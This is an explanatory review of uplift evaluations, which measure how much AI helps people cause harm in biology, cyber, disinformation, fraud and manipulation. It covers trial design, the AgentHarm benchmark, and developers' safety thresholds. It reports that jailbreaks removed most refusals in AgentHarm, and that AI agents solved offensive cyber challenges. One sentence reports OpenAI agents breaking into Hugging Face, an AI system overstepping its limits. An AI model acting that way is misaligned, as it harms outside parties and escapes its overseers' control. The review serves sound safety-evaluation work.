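# Uplift evaluation for disinformation, manipulation, fraud, harassment and economic harm

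## What an uplift evaluation is, as practised for biology, chemistry and cyber

An uplift evaluation is an experiment that measures how much more harm a person could do with an AI system than with the tools they already had. AI developers and government institutes developed the method for biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. In the simplest version, researchers set two similar groups of people the same task and give one group an AI system and the other only the internet. The uplift is how much better the group with the AI system does. Researchers have since begun to apply the idea to disinformation, manipulation, fraud, harassment and economic manipulation, and the older trials are the obvious standard for judging the newer work.

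Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm with a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) beyond what conventional tools already allow. Because the increase is marginal, a model that repeats a textbook's contents gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

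Others define uplift differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such experiments, lists the competing definitions. RAND, an American research organisation, counts any gain in human performance from AI as uplift. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, reserves the word for harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no people involved. The word also implies a gain, whereas a "treatment effect", the ordinary statistical term, can be zero or negative. This matters because the main result of the largest laboratory trial so far was slightly below zero.

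### Capability, refusal and risk

Capability is what a model can do by itself. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tests only capability. The institute ran seven models through two simulated networks, one that takes 32 steps to attack and one that takes seven. No human attacker took part, so the scores don't measure how much better a human attacker would do with a model's help. A model may add little for an expert who needs little of the information it can provide, or for a novice who can't get that information from it.

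A compliance benchmark measures refusal instead of uplift. It sends a model harmful requests and counts how often the model helps. It has no baseline, so useless advice and advice copied from the first page of search results count the same as something new. Because refusals also hide capability, developers often run uplift trials on a helpful-only model, a version without most of its trained refusals, to see what someone could get if the safeguards failed.

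Besides uplift, total risk depends on how many people want to do the harm, whether they can get materials, and whether anyone stops them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release, Anthropic concedes that how far measured uplift translates into real-world risk depends on hands-on laboratory knowledge, operational constraints, and acquisition bottlenecks, which are all hard to quantify.

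### Building a trial

One biology trial illustrates the design. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, helped novices do laboratory work. They brought 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

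A trial starts from a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, how they might do it, and where AI might make it easier. Hong and colleagues considered a novice trying to produce a virus from its known genetic sequence with no expert to ask. Anthropic uses two threat models, one in which people with a basic technical education make known weapons and another in which expert-backed teams make new ones. The choice of threat model affects the rest of the evaluation, including what its results can show. A trial on students, for example, provides little evidence about state laboratories.

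Then comes the task, which cannot be the real thing. Researchers use a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for a harmful one. Hong and colleagues chose five: pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They kept the materials of the tasks unrelated, so that nobody could join the pieces into something dangerous. Participants received a goal and an inventory that included irrelevant reagents, but no instructions. (Whether success on a proxy predicts success on the real task is something researchers have mostly assumed.)

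The participants should resemble the people in the threat model. In this study, they had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and 81% were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to an arm with LLMs and the internet and 76 to an arm with the internet alone. Without random assignment, the more motivated or capable participants might end up mostly in the LLM arm, and their advantage would look like uplift.

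The internet-only arm is the baseline, and it is hard to keep AI out of it. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines, both on the devices and on the network, and let participants read forums but not post in them. Four of the 76 still reported occasional use of AI tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, also lists the risk that control participants use a commercial chatbot after hours or pick up tips from people in the other arm. Such leaks make the measured uplift too small. Anthropic instead compares against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, a baseline that at least stays fixed as AI spreads across the internet.

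Scoring should be blind, meaning that the scorer does not know which arm the work came from. In the laboratory trial, two couriers carried coded samples, mixed across arms, to staff who did not know the allocation, and the analysts wrote the analysis code before they learned it. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot because, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, no placebo for an LLM exists. Cells in a dish are unusually easy to score. But when the output is text, researchers need either experts with a rubric or an LLM judge, a language model that scores text against written criteria, and both make mistakes.

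The last step is to compare the arms on an endpoint, the outcome that counts as success. Good practice is to register the endpoint before the trial starts, so that nobody can choose whichever outcome gives the most favourable result afterwards.

### Three conditions instead of two

Vaccaro and colleagues think two arms are too few. They ask for at least three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools such as web search (H), the AI alone (AI), and people with the AI (HAI). The AI-alone condition catches the case in which the person merely passes on the model's answer. From the three scores they build two ratios:

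U = HAI / H

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

The uplift ratio, U, is 1 when the AI made no difference and 5 when people did five times as well with it. The synergy ratio, S, is above 1 only when a person working with the AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

The study by Zhang and colleagues has all three conditions. It was *in silico*, meaning it was done entirely on computers. Fifty-seven novices worked on hard biology questions and programming tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest, either with several frontier models or with an internet connection and no AI. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, the assisted novices scored 0.413, the unassisted ones 0.104, and the models alone averaged 0.411. So U was about 4 and S, taken against the average model, was about 1, which means the novices did far better with AI but added almost nothing to what the models scored alone.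 On a molecular biology test, assisted novices scored 0.253, well below the 0.492 that models scored alone. They clearly beat the best single model, by 0.278 to 0.211, only on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions.

One long virology task showed no uplift (0.534 with LLMs, 0.582 without). Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave participants the key scientific paper, which removed the searching that an LLM would have saved them. If they are right, a detail of task design can erase an effect that is large everywhere else in the study. Ten people answered all the written questions, alternating between conditions in a fixed order, so their answers carry less information than the same number from many people would.

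### Ratio, difference and odds ratio

Instead of dividing one success rate by the other, a researcher can subtract them and report a difference in percentage points. Medical statisticians often prefer a third measure, the odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so with success rates p₁ (with AI) and p₀ (without),

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

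The three measures can make the same result look quite different. In the table below, the last two rows are invented, and figures that the studies do not report are calculated from their success rates.

| Result | With AI | Without AI | Ratio U | Difference | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core laboratory sequence, Hong and colleagues | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | −1.4 points | 0.78 |
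| Cell culture task, Hong and colleagues | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | +13.5 points | about 1.8 |
| *In silico* biology, Zhang and colleagues | about 17% | about 5% | about 3.4 | about +12 points | 4.16 |
| Invented case A | 1% | 0% | infinite | +1 point | infinite |
| Invented case B | 60% | 0% | infinite | +60 points | infinite |

The odds ratio is close to the plain ratio when success is rare, but the two diverge as success becomes more common, as the cell culture row shows. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate, but the confidence interval for that figure (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is a factor of between three and four. This is still a large effect, but smaller than most readers will take from the headline.

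The invented cases show that U has no finite value when H is zero, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a flag for a novel capability, meaning that the AI has made a harmless person dangerous and the model deserves the closest scrutiny. This is reasonable if H really is zero, but a trial observes only a few people. If three novices in a hundred could do the task unaided, a control group of twenty would contain no successes more than half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54), and a single success in the AI-assisted group would then make U infinite by chance.

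A difference in success rates stays finite and distinguishes case A from case B. Multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the expected number of extra successes. But it can understate changes in rare events. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point but means ten times as many successes, and for a catastrophic harm the tenfold increase is what matters. It is therefore sensible to publish the underlying rates so that readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

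### The same trial with different endpoints

The laboratory trial's preregistered main endpoint was finishing all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so, as did five of the 76 without. The trial found no uplift on this endpoint, with a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.24 to 2.62.

Other endpoints in the same trial suggest that LLMs helped. People with LLMs succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. In cell culture the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). People with LLMs also completed cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the LLM arm reached the step. After the trial they fitted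 a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

The study of 153 people therefore found no effect on completing the whole sequence, but estimated about 1.4 times as much success on an average task. Someone who needs a finished product gains nothing from completing only most of the steps. But Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further in eight weeks may be more likely to finish given longer. The registered endpoint is the more trustworthy test because nobody could choose it after seeing the data, and the interval around the 1.4 estimate includes no effect. Participants also chose which tasks to attempt and when, which makes comparisons between single tasks harder to interpret.

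But the registered endpoint was a weak test of modest uplift. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting completion rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. At the rates that occurred, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect, at least for novices using the chatbots of mid-2025. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that would raise safety concerns, and the upper end of the trial's interval is well below that. Participants in both arms, including those with LLM access, named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

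Methodologists disagree about how much evidence a trial should have to produce. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, lenient corrections for multiple tests, and a formal test of equivalence before anyone claims safety. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is stricter about false alarms in one respect, recommending a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the customary 0.05. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, would replace hypothesis tests with rich description of how people work with the AI, partly because, in their view, regulators and designers do not currently need a single go or no-go answer. That premise looks doubtful, because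 developers do set thresholds, which are results fixed in advance that oblige them to add safeguards or withhold a model, and somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed one.

### Scoring plans on paper

Most of the public trials that Vaccaro and colleagues list have participants write plans or answer questions, which is much faster than weeks of laboratory work. Anthropic's trial for Claude Mythos Preview is a recent and fairly detailed example. The company gave biologists with doctorate-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, 16 hours of working time to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders marked each protocol against a 96-point rubric with 18 critical-failure gates, each for an error that would by itself make the procedure fail.

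Twelve people worked with a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview, ten with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and six with the internet only. Protocols from the Mythos group averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 in the Opus 4.6 group. Anthropic reports that the Mythos group did significantly better than the internet-only group, whose average appears only in a chart. The company had decided to call the result notable if the assisted group averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, far below the Mythos group's average. The best protocol from any of the three groups had two. In five further runs, the model worked as an agent with tools and no human author, and its protocols averaged 4.0, so here too the people added little.

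These results warrant caution because the groups were so small. Participants in an older trial with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those using the newer Opus 4.6, but they could spread their hours over four days, while the others had three. Anthropic warns that differences in conditions may explain some of the gaps. Someone with a perfect protocol would also still have to do the laboratory work, where Hong and colleagues found little effect on completion.

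The trial also shows a problem with the uplift ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend U partly because a ratio has no units and can therefore be compared across tasks. Between the two assisted groups, failures fell from 6.6 to 4.3, an improvement by a factor of about 1.5. Measured by gates passed, which rose from 11.4 to 13.7 of 18, the same improvement is a factor of 1.2. A rubric has no natural zero, so ratios of rubric scores from different trials are not really comparable. Even repeated trials of the same model can give different results. In the table that Vaccaro and colleagues compiled, Claude Sonnet 3.7 has a significant uplift of 2.1 on weapons-acquisition plans in its own system card and an insignificant 1.5 in the card for its successors.

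Sometimes "uplift" is an expert's opinion rather than a comparison. For the same system card, Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists probe Mythos Preview and rate its uplift from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which means specific, actionable help that saves an expert meaningful time. In another exercise, ten biologists with doctorates used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios, and outside graders judged how much uplift it had given each plan. Anthropic describes no group that worked without the model. Chemistry evaluations rest largely on such judgements. Anthropic relied on two experts in defence against chemical weapons. Meta's trial, the only one in the table that covers chemical attacks, combines them with biological attacks and reports only that it found no significant effect, without giving figures.

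### Cyberattacks

Cyber has a randomised trial about as large as the laboratory one. UK AISI commissioned it from RAND, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of different skill levels attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish, half the participants with AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and half without. The attacks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

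The estimates of uplift for completing an attack were mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technically skilled participants. Novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI helped novices get started, through some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, more than it improved their execution throughout. The laboratory results were similar, in that LLMs helped people get further but did not increase the number who finished.

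Safeguards also hindered participants in the cyber trial. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of those who did had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore comes closer to showing what an ordinary user of those products could do. Hong and colleagues used models without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous content, so their laboratory trial is closer to a test of what the models could offer.

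RAND then ran something like the missing AI-alone condition. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that runs commands on a computer by itself, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models as of April 2026. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than 20 dollars in total. The prompts contained no real cyber knowledge, and the human operator did little more than deal with hung processes. People with chatbots had mostly failed the harder challenges in up to eight hours.

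This substantially changes how the first study should be read. Unassisted people almost never completed the harder attacks, so H is close to zero, and U is now very large or infinite for a novice who can install the agent. The first study's finding of no significant uplift applied to people using the chatbots of 2025, and it was out of date within months. Sperisen and colleagues caution that their target systems were passive, whereas a real attacker would face defenders, who may also have AI.

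## Which other harms have been tested, and who asks for the tests

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024) reviewed the evidence on misuse of open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. It was published well before the biology and cyber trials described above. The review covered seven kinds of misuse: spear-phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient), voice-cloning scams, disinformation, sexual images of people made without their consent, child sexual abuse material, cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each, it considered the marginal risk, which is the extra risk to society beyond what closed models or older technology already posed.

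Their method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, then describes how much of the harm already happens without open models and what defences exist, such as spam filters and laws. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add risk, judges how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. An uplift trial can provide evidence that a model helps attackers, but it does not test the defences. Uplift can therefore be high while marginal risk is low, for example if spam filters catch the extra phishing emails.

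Kapoor and colleagues picked one study for each of seven misuses and found six of the studies incomplete. The exception was a 2023 report on child sexual abuse material. By their standard, the studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons contained no evidence of marginal risk. The disinformation study, for example, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but the reviewers object that distributing it, which means maintaining accounts and evading moderation, probably costs much more than writing it.

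In this review, the biosecurity study lacked four of the six steps, more than any other study. But the review covered seven papers, chosen partly because they discussed openness, so it was not a survey of the best evidence. Kapoor and colleagues also mention two biology experiments that compared language models against a baseline of internet access and found no significant gain in access to dangerous information.

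They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images made without consent to be considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 with older techniques. But users could adapt open models to depict a specific person, non-experts could easily use the adapted models, and some models ran on a phone. They based this second judgment on real incidents rather than an experiment.

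### Five kinds of test

The tests that researchers now run on these harms fall into five kinds, and they differ mostly in what they compare the AI with.

A randomised actor-side trial isolates uplift best. To study fraud, researchers could randomly assign people to plan a scam with or without an AI system. But a scam works only if somebody falls for it, so unlike biologists growing cells, the researchers would also have to try the plans on other people to find out whether they work.

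In a target-side experiment, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned participants to either a model or a baseline without AI, then measured their attitudes and behaviour. This isolates the AI's effect on the people it talks to. It also measures uplift if the baseline resembles what someone misusing the AI would otherwise do. A static text is a fair comparison for a propagandist who would otherwise print leaflets, but a poor one for a fraudster who would otherwise phone people.

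Such experiments also don't measure how many people an AI can reach. Suppose a human fraudster talks to 50 people and deceives 2% of them, while a chatbot talks to 5,000 and deceives 1%. The chatbot is half as effective per conversation (U = 0.5), but it deceives 50 people and the human deceives one. A developer who looked only at the effect per person would conclude that the AI made fraud less dangerous.

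Researchers can also build the baseline into an expert rubric. One level of the scale represents what a web search would provide, and only answers above that level count as a gain. The UK AI Security Institute's fraud tasks use this method. It is cheap, needs no volunteers, and distinguishes new help from answers that repeat public material. But the baseline is an expert's opinion of what a search would turn up, and experts may overestimate what a novice can find. The score also doesn't show what anybody would do with the answer.

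In a fourth kind of test, researchers run an agent in a simulated environment and see how much of an operation it completes, as in Anthropic's test of whether a model can run an influence campaign. This resembles the AI-alone condition from the previous section, but without a human baseline for comparison. The lack of a baseline hardly mattered for the harder cyber challenges, which almost nobody completed unaided, but it does matter for propaganda and scams, which people have always managed without AI. A simulated platform may also lack the moderators and sceptical users who would hinder a real campaign.

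Compliance benchmarks are the least able to isolate uplift because they record only whether the model helps. Red-teaming, in which testers try to extract harmful output by any means they can think of, usually has the same limitation. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that these exercises end once the harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely include what a motivated person could have done with ordinary tools.

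### AgentHarm

Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) built *AgentHarm*, a compliance benchmark that covers many of these harms. They wrote ten tasks in each of 11 categories: fraud, cybercrime, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, copyright, drugs, disinformation, hate, violence and terrorism. Each of the 110 tasks has a detailed and an open-ended version, both written with and without a hint about which tool to use first, which makes 440 variants.

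The agent works with simulated tools, such as a search engine and an email program, which return prepared answers and affect nothing outside the test. In one fraud task, it has to find a supplier of forged documents and write to them. The grader checks whether the agent used the three required tools in the right order and sent a suitable message to the right address. Most of these checks use fixed rules. Andriushchenko and colleagues used an LLM judge only for narrow questions, such as whether a message is on topic, because they did not trust one to grade a whole output.

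Each task earns a harm score for the checks the agent passes, with partial credit, and a refusal normally earns nothing. The average is therefore roughly

harm score ≈ (1 − refusal rate) × score on tasks not refused

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused 13.6% of tasks when the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. It scored 84.2% on the rest. Multiplying that score by 0.864, the share of tasks it didn't refuse, gives 72.7%, which matches the reported harm score.

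Without a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 had a harm score of 82.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 13.5%. The difference came mainly from refusals, since Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2%. With the jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only 16.7% and its harm score rose to 68.7%. On the tasks it did not refuse, it scored 81.9%, almost the same as on harmless versions of the same tasks (82%), so the jailbreak removed most of the refusals without making the model noticeably less competent.

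The harmless versions are a baseline for the model's own ability. AgentHarm doesn't test people attempting the tasks without AI, and some of the tasks, such as sending abusive messages, need no special ability. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the tasks as relatively easy and say that completing them is not in itself a dangerous capability. All the prompts are in English, and the user cannot follow up after the first message. The published scores are for 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to current ones.

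Refusal rates still vary widely between developers. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without a jailbreak. The test did not measure whether the arguments would persuade anyone.

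### Coverage by harm

The table gives the strongest kind of test found for each harm. Stronger tests may exist, especially where the table lists only a compliance benchmark or no experiment.

| Harm | Strongest kind of test identified | Example or gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disinformation | Agents in a simulated environment | Anthropic's influence-campaign test; persuasion experiments also bear on single messages |
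| Manipulation | Target-side experiment with a baseline | Google DeepMind |
| Fraud | Expert rubric with a web-search level | UK AI Security Institute |
| Harassment | Compliance benchmark | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Economic manipulation | No test with a human baseline identified | AgentHarm has no category for it |
| Violent extremism | Compliance benchmark | Andriushchenko and colleagues; Kowal and colleagues |
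| Sexual abuse imagery | No experiment identified | Kapoor and colleagues rely on real incidents |

No row in the table has a randomised actor-side trial, the design that produced the main results in biology and cyber. The gap is understandable for sexual abuse imagery, because a trial that asked volunteers to make such images would cause the harm. That reason does not justify the gap for fraud and disinformation. Researchers can measure how well people plan a fictitious scam or campaign without anyone carrying it out, much as they score virus protocols on paper.

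### Thresholds for manipulation

Developers' own safety policies are one reason to run these tests. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its policy on dangerous capabilities. Version 3.1 of that policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), still labels the level exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI, so this is in substance an uplift threshold. The company's biological threshold concerns what poorly resourced actors gain, but this one concerns changes in the people targeted, so a target-side experiment is the natural test.

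None of the wording is a number. Google DeepMind doesn't define "substantially", and it doesn't list the high-stakes contexts alongside the threshold. (Its biological and cyber thresholds have no numbers either.)

The company also sets alert thresholds, based on test results and expert opinion, to signal that a model may soon reach a critical level. When a model sets off an alert, the company assesses it more closely and makes a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before outside release.

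Google DeepMind decides whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with a world without generative AI. When it decides whether to release the model, it may also consider that rival models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would add little risk. If every developer reasoned this way, manipulation could become a severe problem across the industry without any single release looking unacceptable.

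The threshold also concerns capability, so the compliance result for Gemini 3 Pro does not alone show that the model has crossed it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation among the four risk domains the company's policy then covered, along with weapons, cybersecurity and AI research. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation as well as weapons and cyber.

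In the European Union, a regulator asks for the tests. Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer's framework posted by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the same four main categories. Signatories decide for themselves what level of risk is unacceptable, so the code sets no numerical limit for manipulation.

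### Fraud at Meta, persuasion at OpenAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including Meta. Meta's 2025 framework is unusual in covering fraud, which it places under cybersecurity. Meta aims to prevent widespread economic damage from scams that use AI. It committed to stop developing any model that would by itself make such damage possible, and not to release one that would give significant help towards it. This is again an uplift standard, and Meta set no numerical threshold for "significant" or for the damage.

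In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. A model would be rated critical for persuasion if its content were "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests. "Almost anyone" implies a proportion of people, but OpenAI gave no percentage. The threshold is very high, since an AI that could defraud one person in ten would fall well short of it.

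OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, when it published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the new rules, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, and OpenAI considers that persuasion does not meet these criteria. It said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

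OpenAI's new framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. No persuasion experiment measures such harm, so someone would still have to judge whether a shift in beliefs could lead to it. The framework's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable also looks hard for persuasion to meet, because opinions mostly change gradually and can change back. Google DeepMind likewise says that manipulation does harm more slowly, and adds that society can defend itself, but it keeps the category and uses these reasons only to argue against very costly security.

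OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the framework drew criticism. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society but denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. As a compromise, he suggests making persuasion a research category, the class OpenAI had created for possible severe risks that did not yet meet its criteria, such as nuclear threats and autonomous replication. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators, or fold it into its existing rules. Some work on persuasion continued after the removal, but no result could trigger safeguards under the framework.

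In August 2026, OpenAI promised to rewrite its safety rules again, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The changes OpenAI described concern monitoring, isolation during training and cyber capabilities.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares developers' safety practices, recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable. This is feasible in principle, since Anthropic set a numerical cut-off in advance for its virus-protocol trial. A comparable rule for manipulation would specify a population, a behaviour such as sending money, a baseline without AI, and the percentage-point difference from that baseline at which the developer must act. Google DeepMind already runs experiments with most of these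 elements. Choosing the threshold difference is difficult because a developer would need to know how an effect on paid volunteers translates into severe harm, and Google DeepMind calls research on that question nascent.

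## Disinformation and influence operations

Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive people. An influence operation is an organised campaign to promote false or misleading stories, usually by people who hide who they are. The standard example is the campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran around the 2016 US election. Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) report in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* that, at the campaign's height, 400 staff published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week through 470 pages, accounts and groups, and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. The campaign shows that people could run large operations before chatbots existed, though researchers still debate what effect it had.

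An operation involves several jobs, and AI may help with some more than others. Williams and colleagues divide the work into four stages: writing fake news articles, creating social media accounts, posting about the articles from those accounts, and replying to the posts so that the story looks popular. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses ten phases, which fit roughly under five headings: planning (studying the audience and designing a story), account setup, content writing, distribution (relaying the material between accounts, working it into ordinary conversations and amplifying it), and adaptation (assessing the results and revising the campaign).

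A large gain at one stage of an influence operation may do little for the operation as a whole. If writing took up a fifth of the budget, for example, making the text free would cut the total cost by only 20%. Kapoor and colleagues raised this objection, arguing that distributing propaganda probably costs much more than writing it.

Most experiments test content, the easiest stage of a campaign to study in a survey. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared AI articles with real propaganda, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated social media posts. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a real website that switched to AI. Only the studies by Anthropic and by Olejnik and colleagues cover a whole campaign, and both do so in simulation.

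| Study | Stages covered | What the AI is compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Content | Real foreign propaganda; no article |
| Williams and colleagues | Content and account profiles | Text written by researchers |
| Dash and colleagues | Content, shown repeatedly | Identical copied posts; control posts |
| Wack and colleagues | Choice of stories and content | The same site before it used AI |
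| Anthropic | Whole campaign, simulated | Other Claude models |
| Olejnik and colleagues | Whole campaign, simulated | The same simulation without operators |

### AI articles against real propaganda

Goldstein and colleagues ran their survey in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. They started with six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert, probably state-aligned campaigns from Iran or Russia. One claimed that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria. For each topic, the team gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model, a sentence or two with the article's main point, and three propaganda articles on unrelated topics as style examples. GPT-3 then wrote three new articles on the topic.

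The 8,221 American participants each read articles on two of the six topics and rated how much they agreed with the main claim. They also rated the claims on the other four topics without reading anything, and these ratings served as the control. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| What participants read | Agreed with the claim | Gain over no article | Gain relative to real propaganda |
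| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No article | 24.4% | – | – |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | 19.1 points | 0.83 |
| GPT-3, without articles that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 points | 0.92 |
| GPT-3, with better prompts | 46.4% | 22.0 points | 0.96 |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points | 1 |
| GPT-3, with better prompts and the best article per topic | 52.7% | 28.3 points | 1.23 |

GPT-3's articles were persuasive compared with no article, but measuring uplift requires comparing them with real propaganda, which foreign governments could already produce. Articles that GPT-3 produced with almost no human effort were slightly less persuasive than the real propaganda. With a little more effort, the researchers discarded the two of 18 articles that failed to make the intended claim, and the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant.

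The 52.7% in the last row, which suggests uplift, is probably too high. Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to pick the best of three articles on each topic, and the highest of three scores is likely to overstate an article's true effect because of random variation. The real propaganda had only one article per topic, so its scores were not inflated in this way. A real propagandist would have to choose before publication, though they could test drafts on a small audience first.

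The experiment therefore suggests that articles written by a 2021 model could be roughly as persuasive as real propaganda. The benefit to a propagandist would mostly be saved labour, which Goldstein and colleagues didn't measure because they didn't time people writing propaganda with and without GPT-3. They expected newer models to be at least as persuasive. Participants gave their opinions straight after reading a single article, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts.

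### Passing as human

An operation that invents citizens also needs readers to believe they are real. Williams and colleagues tested this with 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. They asked each model for news openings, account biographies, posts and replies, and had another team of researchers write their own versions. In three experiments with 2,340 people in the UK, each participant saw 15 items from one model and 15 human-written items for each type of text and guessed which were which.

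The researchers measured each model's "humanness", the share of its items that people labelled as human. Nine of the 13 models averaged at least 50%. Meta's Llama 3 reached 62% and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro 59%, and people labelled text from these two models as human more often than they did human-written text.

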